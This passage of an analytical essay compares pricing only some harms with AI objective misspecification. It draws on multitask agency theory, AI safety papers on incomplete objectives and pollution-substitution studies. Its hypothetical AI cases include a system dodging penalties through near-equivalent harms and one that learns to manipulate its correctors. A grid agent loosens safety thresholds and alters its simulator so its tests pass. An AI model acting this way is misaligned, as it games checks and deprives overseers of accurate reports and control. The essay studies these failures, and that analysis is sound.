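*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the school gains from a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, respectively. The *C* terms describe how the teacher's personal cost of effort rises. *C*₁₂ measures how much harder extra effort on basic skills makes further effort on thinking skills, while *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how much harder extra effort on each task makes further effort on that same task. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is a displacement ratio, the effort the teacher withdraws from thinking skills for each unit added to basic skills. The formula's numerator has the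 same form as the second-best tax.

The denominator accounts for risk. A noisy test makes the teacher's pay uncertain, and the school has to compensate a teacher who dislikes that uncertainty. The bonus therefore shrinks as the noise, σ² (sigma squared), or the teacher's dislike of risk, *r*, increases. If the test is exact, the denominator equals one.

Suppose the test is exact, an extra hour on basic skills is worth $30 to the school, and an extra hour on thinking skills is worth $40. If each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from thinking skills, the best bonus is $30 − $20, or $10. If it takes a full hour, the formula gives −$10, a penalty for good scores. Teachers could easily respond to the penalty by letting their pupils do badly. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that where an agent can lower measured performance without effort, the best bonus may be zero, however accurate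 the test is. If the two kinds of effort help each other, *C*₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a starker result about a builder remodelling a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with neither is worth nothing. The builder cares only about the total hours worked. If the owner offers even a tiny bonus for punctuality, the builder will spend every hour on finishing on time, so a flat fee is best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

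The flat fee works because the builder in the model enjoys working up to a point and, within that limit, is happy to divide the hours as the owner asks. But a polluting firm earns $30 more from A than from C, so without the charge it chooses A and does $40 of harm. Weak prices make sense when the agent would behave tolerably without any, or when a stronger price would push it toward a worse harm than the one it already does.

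Holmstrom and Milgrom find some support for their theory in fast food. At the time, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus for sales or profit. This fits the model, in which a franchisee owns the long-term value of the business and won't ruin it for this month's sales, but an employed manager with a large sales bonus might. Other theories could also explain the pattern.

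Employers who can't rely on bonuses can instead restrict what employees do. It is easier to ban personal phone calls at work than to hold them to 2% of the day. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the harder an employee's performance is to measure, the weaker the bonus should be and the more outside activities the employer should forbid. The employer should sometimes forbid an activity that is more valuable than one it allows, because the employee would be tempted to spend too long on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. Applied to harms, their result favours a low price and a short list of permitted methods when much of the damage is hard to measure.

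They also recommend dividing the work, where possible, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The employer can then tie the first person's pay closely to results without drawing effort away from the second person's tasks. By the same reasoning, an AI company might let people whose pay doesn't depend on sales decide whether to release a model.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

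An AI system's designers often deal with bad behaviour one action at a time. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a system that ranks some action X as best. If its designers dislike X and add a penalty for it to the objective, the system may next choose the action most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

Yudkowsky imagines a system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it grows more capable, it plans to give people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that. It turns to cocaine, and then to designing a drug that isn't on the list. When they penalise it for giving people drugs of any kind by force, it considers building a separate machine to do the job, then paying humans to do it, then running advertisements for heroin. After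 one more penalty it goes back to helping with the garbage, and all seems well. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains to produce the same effect directly, it is too capable for anyone to edit.

The replacement tends to resemble X, because whatever made X score well often makes similar actions score well too. Similar actions also tend to do about the same damage. Moving from heroin to cocaine, for example, gives a displacement ratio of about one, so the penalty achieves almost nothing. Method B, however, is unlike Method A and ten times as harmful, so a penalty that moves the optimiser from A to B increases the harm.

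Arbital lists conditions for the problem to recur. The system has to be searching for whatever achieves its goal, so that blocking one route sends it to another. The options must be too many and too varied for anyone to check. A designer who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can be certain that no other square is equivalent to it, but a designer who forbids a drug can't be certain that no other drug is equivalent. Finally, the designers must be unable to state exactly what they want. Chess programs don't need endless patches, because the rules define checkmate completely.

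A rule change in a naval wargame had a similar effect in the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had designed a fleet that swapped damaged warships for undamaged ones held in the rear as fuel tenders, so the organisers changed the rules to make swapping slower. By Lenat's account, the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed, including one for a ship that sank itself when damaged to avoid slowing the fleet.

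Yudkowsky concludes that designers should restrict a system to a list of approved kinds of action, instead of letting it do anything they haven't prohibited. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's short list of permitted activities. It also has a drawback, since a system confined to approved methods won't find good ones that nobody thought of.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the story mainly shows how hopeless it is to maximise a simple goal and patch it with penalties. Christiano thought reasonable designers would instead build systems that don't maximise any explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky suspected that such systems would end up maximising something over a wide range of options anyway. If Christiano is right, the problem applies less to AI systems than to companies, which maximise something simple and face lists of penalties.

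Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, proposed making use of the patches. He imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and the same happens with red and black vases. After a few such patches, the robot could infer from what they have in common that it shouldn't break vases. Even a single patch requires some generalising of this kind, because the robot must recognise a white vase in any room and any light. Armstrong hoped that with enough varied patches, a system might infer prohibitions very different from the examples, such as a rule against imprisoning small children.

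We can reasonably expect this to work for vases, because "don't break vases" is a simpler rule than "don't break white, blue, red or black vases", and learning methods tend to favour simple rules that fit the examples. The cost model in *Safe RLHF* depends on this kind of generalisation. But the simplest rule isn't always the one the designers meant. If every patch follows a human complaint, "don't let humans notice" also fits the examples, and Armstrong worried that a system might learn to manipulate the people correcting it. Yudkowsky doubts that examples could ever cover enough cases. The set of molecules described by the word "poisonous" has a very complicated shape, and the set of outcomes that people would call bad is more complicated still.

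A system that generalises from its patches also penalises itself for harms that resemble the listed ones. This offers less protection against something like B, which may resemble nothing on the list.

### What makes harms substitutes or complements

An agent can cut a listed harm by doing less of the activity that causes it or by doing the activity differently. Doing less usually reduces every harm the activity causes, so *k* is negative, unless customers switch to a rival, as in carbon leakage. Doing it differently can raise or lower the other harms. Burning less coal cuts soot along with carbon, while washing smoke moves the dirt into the river. The effect on other harms depends on which response costs the agent least, which a regulator can't always tell in advance.

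A limited resource can make two good efforts compete, as teaching time does in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, but it can also make two harms decrease together. The economist Don Fullerton explained in *R&D World* how a carbon tax on one industry might reduce emissions in others. If the taxed industry can easily replace fuel with windmills and better machinery, it will draw labour and capital away from the rest of the economy, which may then produce and pollute less. Fullerton thought this was most likely in electricity, because customers buy nearly the same amount whatever the price.

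How a price on one harm affects another depends as much on the policy covering the second harm as on the technology. *Multiple Pollutants, Uncovered Sectors, and Suboptimal Environmental Policies* (Fullerton and Karney, 2014) models a carbon tax on coal-fired power plants that also emit sulphur dioxide. If sulphur is only taxed, the carbon tax can raise or lower sulphur emissions. If a binding cap limits sulphur, total sulphur emissions stay at the cap and the side effect on welfare disappears. A later version (Fullerton and Karney, 2018) shows that when sulphur emissions do change, the effect on welfare depends partly on whether sulphur's price is above or below the damage it does. If the price is already too high, an increase in sulphur emissions can improve welfare.

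In *Prices vs Quantities with Multiple Pollutants*, Ambec and Coria (2011) asked how a regulator should control two pollutants when it doesn't know firms' cleanup costs. A tax on one and a quota on the other is sometimes best if cleaning up one makes the other cheaper to clean up, even when the two are equally harmful and equally costly to remove. If cleaning up one makes the other more expensive to clean up, the regulator does better to tax both or set quotas for both.

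Caps, taxes and quotas all require someone to have listed the second harm. For unlisted harms, the regulator has to judge how the agent is likely to cut its bill. If an AI company must pay when its models leak data or give dangerous answers, it might test every model for longer, which would probably also catch some faults that nobody had thought to charge for. Or it might keep its most capable models for its own staff, where no customer can sue. Its listed harms would fall just as far, but it would pay nothing for any danger from using those models inside the company, and that danger could grow.

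## What changes as the optimiser becomes more capable

In the three-method example, taxing method A was worthwhile only if the chance that the agent had found the far more harmful method B was below about 2.6%. A more capable agent searches more of its options, so it is more likely to have found B. Two groups of researchers have studied the limiting case, where an optimiser reliably finds whatever scores highest, and both proved that a flawed objective then leads to disaster under certain conditions. Neither group was writing about taxes or liability, so their results apply to a list of priced harms only where those conditions hold.

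### An objective that leaves things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values *L* attributes of the world and builds a robot whose objective includes only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. The person prefers more of every attribute. Harms fit the model if we reverse their sign, so that less smoke counts as more clean air. An agent facing a price list is such a robot, because its objective includes only its earnings and the listed harms.

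All the attributes compete for one limited stock of resources, and each has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as the resources allow.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and they value the site at the sum of the four. Users' attention and space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective.

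Suppose all four attributes start at 5 and have floors of zero. The total value is 20, the most the site can achieve. A robot that maximises revenue plus engagement will raise both to about 7.07, which uses the whole allowance of 100 and leaves nothing for diversity or well-being. The objective rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

A site that starts with plenty of diversity and well-being does better at first:

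| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 7 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | no limit |

The displacement ratio here is the ratio of unlisted attributes lost to listed ones gained. Since every unit is worth the same, optimisation helps until the ratio reaches one and does damage after that. The rows share the same objective and differ only in the robot's progress. Someone who tested a weak robot and saw the value rise from 16 to 20 would have no warning of the damage a stronger one would do.

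Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove (Theorem 1) that if the robot settles anywhere, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its floor. The theorem requires that the objective has no jumps and rises with each attribute it mentions, and that every attribute uses some of the shared resource. If well-being were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on revenue. That would raise its objective, so the robot can't have settled.

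Reaching the floor isn't always bad. A new site with no revenue or engagement, and with diversity and well-being both at 5, has a value of 10. The same robot would raise this to 14.1. A capable robot might also find more resources. If it doubled the allowance to 200, it would end with 10 units each of revenue and engagement, for a value of 20, the most the site could achieve before. So extra resources can make up for neglected attributes, but only if people would accept more of one attribute in place of another; more advertising revenue, for example, can't make up for a lack of breathable air.

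### How far the unlisted attributes can fall

Theorem 2 is about unlimited losses. The website example can't illustrate it, because the square of well-being grows again below zero, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. A different example has two attributes with a fixed total, so raising either by one unit lowers the other by one unit. Today's level of each is zero, and a level of *x* is worth 1 − 2^(−*x*), so each further gain adds less value and each further loss removes more. The robot's objective includes only one of the two attributes. If the other can fall no lower than −3, the robot takes the total value from zero to about −6. If the limit is −10, the total value ends at about −1,022.

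Theorem 2 states that, for any level of value *u*, however low, every incomplete objective leads to a value of *u* or less if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is true exactly when the set of possible states worth at least any given amount is always compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely explain this condition as meaning that if you push the world too far in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. The condition holds, for example, if values and resource costs add up across attributes, each attribute's benefit per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, and no attribute ever becomes almost free.

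The proof starts with the set of all possible states worth at least *u*. Because this set is compact, one state in it scores highest on the robot's objective. From there the robot can still lower the omitted attribute, if the floor allows it, and spend the freed resources on something its objective includes. The new state scores higher than anything in the set, so it must be worth less than *u*. A robot that gets close enough to its highest possible score therefore ends up outside the set. When the set isn't compact, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete objective that a robot can pursue for ever while the value keeps returning to *u* or above.

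Many ordinary harms can get only so bad. Once a factory has completely ruined a river, for example, it can't damage it further. Catastrophes can get much worse, so the theorem gives the most reason for concern about the harms that a price list is most likely to miss.

### When unlisted harms don't compete for resources

Both proofs rely on the robot gaining something by lowering an attribute that its objective omits. If well-being used no resources, lowering it would free nothing. Suppose the squares of the other three attributes can add up to 75, and all four attributes start at 5 again. The robot still reduces diversity to zero, but it has no reason to change well-being, and the four attributes end up totalling 17.2. The robot might still damage well-being by accident, since nothing in its objective prevents that. Or well-being might improve along with engagement, just as soot falls when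 a power station burns less coal.

In the model, the displacement ratio is in effect positive for every unlisted harm, which isn't true of harms with a common cause. For a price list, the theorem applies to harms that the agent must use resources to prevent, which include many of the worrying ones. For example, testing an AI model for dangerous abilities takes staff and computing time that a company could use on its products.

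Greater capability can also create competition where there was none. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) mention the common analogy of people who unintentionally harm animals by cutting down a rainforest. A village without saws leaves the forest alone, so its objective can omit the animals without harming them. Once the villagers can turn the forest into timber and farmland, the same objective becomes deadly to the animals.

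The theorem has two further conditions that a price list may not meet. The robot must keep optimising to the limit, whereas real companies often stop at something good enough. The list must also stay fixed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who rewrites the objective often enough can keep the robot useful. The theorem doesn't apply to a charge on the total loss that other people suffer, because that charge covers every attribute. This is another reason to charge for outcomes where someone can measure them.

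### A complete list with the wrong prices

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) also examines when maximising a simplified measure of value is harmful. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026), Neth found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work insightful but too narrow, because an objective that includes every attribute can still be too simple if it weighs them badly.

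Cross and colleagues studied objectives of this second kind. They proved that for every state where no attribute can rise without another falling, some objective that rewards every attribute leads a powerful optimiser to that state. So if one of these states is terrible for people, an objective that includes every attribute but weights them wrongly can produce it. Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it buys the cheapest ingredients and serves as many meals as it can, and the customers get no satisfaction.

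However, Cross and colleagues proved only that such weights exist, and moderately wrong weights may do little damage. If the website's objective counts diversity and well-being at half their true worth, the robot settles at about 3.2 for each of them and 6.3 for each of the other two attributes, for a total value of 19.0. The total falls to 15.5 if they count at a tenth of their true worth, and to 14.1 if they are left out. Counting them at half their worth therefore still prevents more than four-fifths of the loss caused by leaving them out.

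A rough price can work even better when the agent switches between methods. In the three-method example, B earns $20 more than C and does $400 of unlisted harm. Any charge above $20, a twentieth of the harm, makes C the better choice for the agent, so a regulator could badly underestimate the harm and still prevent it. In both examples, an inaccurate price leads to far less damage than no price.

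### How much a safe objective has to contain

In an earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider objectives that, like liability and taxes on damage, score only outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. They imagine an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the system loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could rule this out if they foresaw it, but they lack the information to foresee every such failure.

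Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. In the first, an agent chooses its behaviour knowing nothing about the world or what people want. A robot like this falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The best average result of such behaviour is called the contemporary value. In the second, an agent knows the world perfectly but maximises an objective unrelated to what people want, so it could rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The best average result in this case is called the primordial value. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two values. On this definition, the danger comes from agents that are very competent at the wrong task rather than from incompetent ones.

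Marklund and colleagues have since changed their minds about part of this. In their November 2026 paper on catastrophic performance, they call a definition based on an unrelated goal "problematic" because it depends on nonobvious facts about what an agent with such a goal would achieve. They now compare performance with what happens when nobody deploys an agent, and with a world whose state has nothing to do with human preferences, as when random blocks fill a world in the computer game Minecraft where players had built a city. A catastrophe is then a loss of much of what people have built up, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

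The main theorem gives the smallest amount of information about people's wishes that a safe objective can contain. The unit is the bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An objective that keeps a perfect optimiser's average performance at or above the threshold *t* must contain at least

(1/*a*) × [*t* × log₂(*t*/*b*) + (1 − *t*) × log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*))] bits

Here *b* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the result. The attainability, *a*, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the outcome for which this chance is highest.

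A toy case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose each possible outcome has a 1% chance of being safe, and we sort the outcomes at random into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will pick the outcome in that group that its objective ranks highest. For the result to be safe half the time, a safe outcome has to rank highest in about half the groups. Information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the objective needs separate information for each. Raising the chance of safety in one group from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits, and the designer can't reduce the total by concentrating on some groups and neglecting the rest.

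The general proof doesn't use the groups. If the agent can't achieve any single outcome with a probability above one in a million, its average result can be no better than the average of the million outcomes the objective ranks highest. Those outcomes therefore have to be good on average, and each one adds to the information required.

### What the formula gives in practice

With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term *b* of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the formula gives 2.33 × 1,000,000, or about 2.3 million bits. That is 291 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph. The inputs have to be much smaller before the requirement becomes prohibitive:

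| Attainability | Baseline term | Bits needed, at least | File size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 2.3 million | 291 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 9.0 million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 2.3 billion | 291 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 | 2.3 trillion | 291 gigabytes |
| 1 in a billion billion | 0.01 | 2.3 billion billion | 291,000 terabytes |

Making the baseline term ten thousand times smaller increases the requirement less than fourfold, because the formula takes the term's logarithm. Attainability affects the requirement far more. At one in a trillion, the objective would still fit on a laptop, but people might be unable to supply the information. A person's judgement of which of two answers is better conveys at most one bit. An objective trained only on such judgements would need at least 2.3 million of them in the first row, which a large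 company could collect, and nearly 300 from every person alive in the fourth.

Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. They suppose that for a coding agent, specifying one outcome, a full record of everything the agent will observe, might take terabytes, and that the designer must provide for millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula uses the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, and that depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long the records are. If one record in a hundred is safe, picking one out takes fewer than seven bits. It takes a terabyte only if safe records are as rare as one in 2 to the power of eight trillion.

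They could be that rare, because almost every possible terabyte of data is noise, and a company whose records had turned to noise would be in serious trouble. But one short rule, that noise is bad, would exclude nearly all of those records, and the theorem assumes that no such rule exists.

### The assumptions behind the bound

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the agent cannot learn from one bad blackout whether the next is bad. Under this assumption, no feature of an outcome can be evidence of whether it is good, not even a court's finding that thousands of people suffered losses. This is a poor description of liability, which depends on courts being able to recognise harm, and of a learned cost model, which works by treating similar answers alike.

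Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version, in which they sort outcomes into clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same value, and values are independent between clusters. The formula stays the same, except that *a* becomes the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in a given cluster. They argue that this would hardly help, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they describe, an agent that can reach one outcome in a cluster can reach them all, so *a* doesn't change.

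The result depends heavily on that step. A cluster might contain a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million. If they are all attainable in the same environments, the cluster's attainability is also one in a million, and the requirement is still 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently of one another, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the requirement falls to under four bits. A cluster such as "the grid runs normally" seems closer to the second case, since almost any environment allows some version of it. With a requirement of four bits, the theorem no longer rules out writing a safe objective, though doing so may still be hard. Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

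The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to what the agent can attain. The November paper gives reasons to doubt this, at least for outcomes close to the present. People have spent a long time shaping their surroundings to suit themselves, and they evolved to want the oxygen that the Earth already had.

Under the formula, an agent that could bring about any outcome at will would have an attainability of one, and its designer would, unexpectedly, need to identify only a single safe outcome. The predicted danger depends on the assumption that the agent knows its environment completely and finds the exact maximum of its objective, which no company does. Marklund and colleagues add that AI systems in use today often have fixed parameters and aren't explicitly maximising anything, although some researchers worry that the systems behave as if they were.

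Finally, in the theorem, the designer has to settle the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Governments revise their lists of taxed harms and courts decide new cases, and both add information that the theorem leaves out. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating to help for the same reason.

The theorem therefore explains the danger of relying on a price list better than it measures that danger. If good outcomes followed no pattern, no list of practical length could make a perfect optimiser safe. We don't know how much of that difficulty remains when good outcomes do follow patterns.

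### Why a little optimisation can help

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that stronger optimisation of an imperfect measure doesn't always make things worse. The effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment, and it can reverse as the optimiser becomes stronger.

Cross and colleagues describe an AI system that controls the switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People assign a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 to turning only the second, 0.4 to turning only the first, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. The system's objective matches these values for the first three options but assigns 1.0 to the crash.

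Suppose that before optimisation the system crashes the trains one time in a thousand and otherwise chooses each of the other three options equally often. Optimisation then multiplies the chance of each option by e^(pressure × score), where pressure measures how hard the system optimises, and rescales the chances to add up to one.

| Pressure | Average value to people | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
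| 0 | 0.67 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 0.62 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 98.5% |

Under light pressure, the system mostly learns to avoid delays, and people benefit. The crash scores only slightly higher than the option that is actually best and starts out rare, so it becomes common only under heavy pressure. The average value can hide the growing danger, since it rises a little between pressures of 10 and 20 while the chance of a crash triples.

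Cross and colleagues proved that, in a world that varies continuously, testing can't completely rule out an objective that gives its highest score to the worst possible state. However strictly the test limits how often and how far an objective may depart from people's values, such an objective can still pass if the high score is confined to a very narrow spike around that state. They acknowledge that the objective they construct isn't a natural one, and that they haven't shown how likely training is to produce anything like it.

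Marklund and colleagues call their result Goldilocks' Law. They start with the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the world, choose among them at random, then tilt the choice towards those that score higher on the objective, using the same formula as in the railway example. They prove that, however few bits of information the objective is allowed, some objective and some amount of pressure do better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in how good they really are.

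The proof uses an objective made of a small fraction of the true value plus random noise. Under very light optimisation pressure, the noise raises the chances of good and bad policies equally often, so its effects cancel on average, while the fraction of true value shifts the choice towards better policies. The improvement may be tiny, and the proof doesn't cover every poor objective. A missing price isn't random noise, because it errs in the same direction every time.

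Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete objective still improves matters, for small enough changes, if it lists the attributes that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resource. For the website whose attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, those are revenue and engagement, and listing them helps until all four attributes reach 5. This supports a regulator starting with the harms whose reduction does the most good per unit of resource, and reviewing the list as those harms shrink. The result assumes that the robot never sacrifices more of an unlisted attribute than its gain requires. Otherwise, the robot might give up any amount of well-being for a negligible gain in revenue, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

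The designer of an AI system can limit the pressure directly. Developers often penalise a language model during training for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which has much the same effect as a low number in the first column of the railway table. A government cannot do this by taxing a company, because a tax changes what the company earns from each option but not how thoroughly it searches for the most profitable one.

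## What polluters and banks did when only some harms were priced

For decades, American factories and banks have operated under rules that made some harms expensive but not others. Many responded by doing less harm. Others practised regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging an activity to avoid a rule or charge without changing the activity's substance. Economists' estimates of how much harm moved this way range from no detectable amount to enough to cancel the rules' whole benefit.

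### From air to water

The US Clean Air Act limits six common air pollutants. When a monitor records more than the limit, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can declare the surrounding county in violation. The state then has to cut pollution there, partly by negotiating stricter permits with factories. Like a tax, a stricter permit makes air pollution more expensive, because filters and scrubbers use energy and leave waste that the factory must dispose of. Factories face no comparable pressure over much of their water pollution. They report releases of 689 chemicals to the EPA's Toxic Release Inventory, while the priority list under the Clean Water Act has 126.

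Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, tested whether factories under pressure to clean up their smoke polluted water instead. Gibson's 2016 working paper of the same title sets out the method. Using reports from 1992 to 2014, Gibson found that the rules for airborne particles had cut emissions only at factories within about a kilometre of a monitor that recorded a violation. Gibson treated these factories as regulated and compared changes in their pollution with changes at unregulated factories over the same years. Regulation cut particle emissions by 38%.

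The equation for substitution is

ln(*W*/*A*) = factory effect + year effect + β × *regulated*

*W* and *A* are a factory's emissions into water and air in a given year. The factory effect accounts for permanent differences between factories, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected all factories. *Regulated* equals one once the rules apply to a factory and zero before, so β (beta) measures how much regulation changed the ratio. Gibson estimated β at 1.02. Since *e* to the power of 1.02 is 2.77, the ratio of water to air pollution rose by 177%.

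Gibson used the ratio of water pollution to air pollution because a regulated factory may also produce less. Suppose a factory used to put 100 pounds of pollution into the air and 10 into the river, then halved its production and now emits 40 and 8. Its water pollution has fallen, but by less than its production, and the ratio has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2. The ratio would also rise if air pollution fell and water pollution stayed the same, with no extra harm downstream. Gibson therefore also estimated water pollution separately, and found that it rose by 105%.

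The increase is smaller in pounds than the percentage suggests, because these factories released five or six times as much into the air as into water. For every six pounds that used to go into the air, regulation removed about 2.3 and added about one to the water, a displacement ratio of roughly one half. On these figures, the rules did more harm than good at the regulated factories only if a pound in the water does more than about twice the damage of a pound in the air. Gibson didn't try to settle that, and notes that few good studies examine what water pollution does to health.

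The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in water pollution runs from 6% to nearly 300%. When Gibson moved the one-kilometre boundary by 50 or 100 metres either way, the estimate fell to between 46% and 90%, and none of the four new estimates was significant at the usual 5% level. Metal producers also fit the result poorly, because their water pollution more than tripled while their air pollution fell by only about 4%, though few of them were regulated and both figures are imprecise. In support of the result, factories that were near violating monitors but had no air pollution to shift showed no significant rise in water pollution.

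Earlier researchers had mostly found no such shift. In *Estimating Regulation-Induced Substitution* (2003), Greenstone found no evidence that the Clean Air Act pushed the iron and steel industry's pollution into water or land between 1987 and 1997. Gamper-Rabindran reached a similar conclusion about chemical manufacturers in 2009. In 1996, Sigman found no shift in chlorinated solvents due to the Act, but did find one in response to the price of hazardous waste disposal.

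Gibson gives two reasons for the difference. Greenstone and Gamper-Rabindran compared whole counties, which mixes the few factories regulators pressed with the many they left alone. They also measured yearly changes in emissions, but a factory that installs a filter makes one large cut and then stays at the new level. When Gibson repeated the analysis with their methods, the effects nearly vanished.

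The first reason is convincing because regulated factories supply only about 5% of the reports from violating counties. If water pollution doubled at those factories and didn't change elsewhere, the county-wide average would rise by about 4%, well within the margin of error of Gibson's own county-wide estimate. The older studies could easily have missed a real shift at the regulated factories by averaging it with the other factories.

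### From one factory to another

A company can also move pollution between its own factories. In counties that met the air standards, Gibson compared factories whose owners had a regulated factory elsewhere with factories whose owners did not. In the published article, regulating an average factory raises air emissions at the same company's unregulated factories by 11%. The estimate was 17% in an earlier version, *Dirty and perverse* (Gibson 2014), and 13% in 2016.

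Even a small percentage increase in emissions at each unregulated factory can add up, because a company may have many of them. In the 2016 version, the average affected company had 1.4 regulated factories, each emitting 8,970 pounds of particles a year beforehand, and 21 unregulated ones emitting 717 pounds each. The regulated factories cut 1.4 × 38% × 8,970, or about 4,770 pounds. The unregulated ones added 21 × 13% × 1.4 × 717, or about 2,740 pounds, which cancelled 57% of the cut.

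The abstract of the published article no longer gives a share. The same calculation gives about 49% with the abstract's figure of 11% and the other numbers unchanged. Neither share is precise, because the statistical uncertainty in the 13% figure alone means that the share could be anywhere from about 13% of the cut to all of it.

The share of the harm that moved was probably smaller than the share of the pounds of pollution that moved. Counties that met the standards had, on average, a third as many people as counties in violation. If damage is proportional to population, shifting 57% of the pounds cancels only about 19% of the benefit. Gibson therefore thinks the rules may have done good overall. Moving carbon emissions to a less populated county would not reduce their harm, so Gibson expects similar local rules for carbon to be largely ineffective.

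Samy Soliman (2020), in *Intrafirm Leakage*, found a larger effect than Gibson did after the EPA tightened its ozone standard in 2004 and brought about 200 more counties under regulation. Large listed companies emitted more ozone-forming chemicals at their unregulated factories and ran more factories in unregulated counties. Together these changes cancelled the whole reduction at the regulated factories. Soliman suggests the estimates differ because ozone rules disrupted production more and because better ownership records linked more factories to their real parent companies. Soliman also counted relocated factories, which Gibson did not.

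Existing factories elsewhere made up the lost production only in industries whose products are easy to transport. A cement maker, for example, can't easily supply its local customers from a distant plant. The most productive companies expanded in unregulated counties, while the least productive closed regulated factories. This is roughly what one would expect if more capable optimisers displace more harm, but in Samy Soliman's model the productive companies move because they are big enough to recover the cost of a new factory, not because they are cleverer. Displacement isn't universal. Soliman cites research on the European carbon market in which the signs of shifting within companies were not statistically significant.

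### A carbon price that raised toxic releases

All these air rules worked through permits, but California has put a price on carbon dioxide since 2013. Factories there that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of it a year need tradable allowances. Toxic chemicals were still limited by existing permits but carried no new charge. Lee and Kaul (2025), in *Robbing Peter to Pay Paul*, compared these factories with similar ones in other states, 1,100 in all, from 2010 to 2018. They estimate that the carbon price raised toxic releases by 34% (confidence interval 26% to 42%). Earlier research had found that the price cut greenhouse gas emissions by 3% to 9%.

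Waste treatment linked the two harms because it produced about 15% of the factories' greenhouse gases. Lee and Kaul argue that many factories had been treating more waste than the law required, to please investors or avoid trouble with activists, and that the carbon price made this voluntary work more expensive. The data are consistent with this explanation. Relative to the other factories, the Californian ones generated slightly less toxic waste after 2013, but treated less of it and released more. They cut back only on treatment inside California, where the carbon price applied.

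Factories that had already redesigned their processes to create less toxic waste had less need for treatment, and their toxic releases fell. The same carbon price was associated with a rise in toxic releases at one kind of factory and a fall at another, so the displacement ratio depended on equipment the factories had chosen earlier.

Releases of less dangerous chemicals rose more than releases of more dangerous ones on all five of the measures of danger that Lee and Kaul used. Releases of the chemicals that build up most in living things didn't rise detectably. This counts against the fear that an optimiser under pressure will drift towards the most harmful option available. But regulators also watched the more dangerous chemicals more closely, and factories that the EPA had recently penalised raised their releases much less than others. Having an environmental group in the same county made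 no significant difference. Factories may therefore have held back more from fear of the regulator than from conscience.

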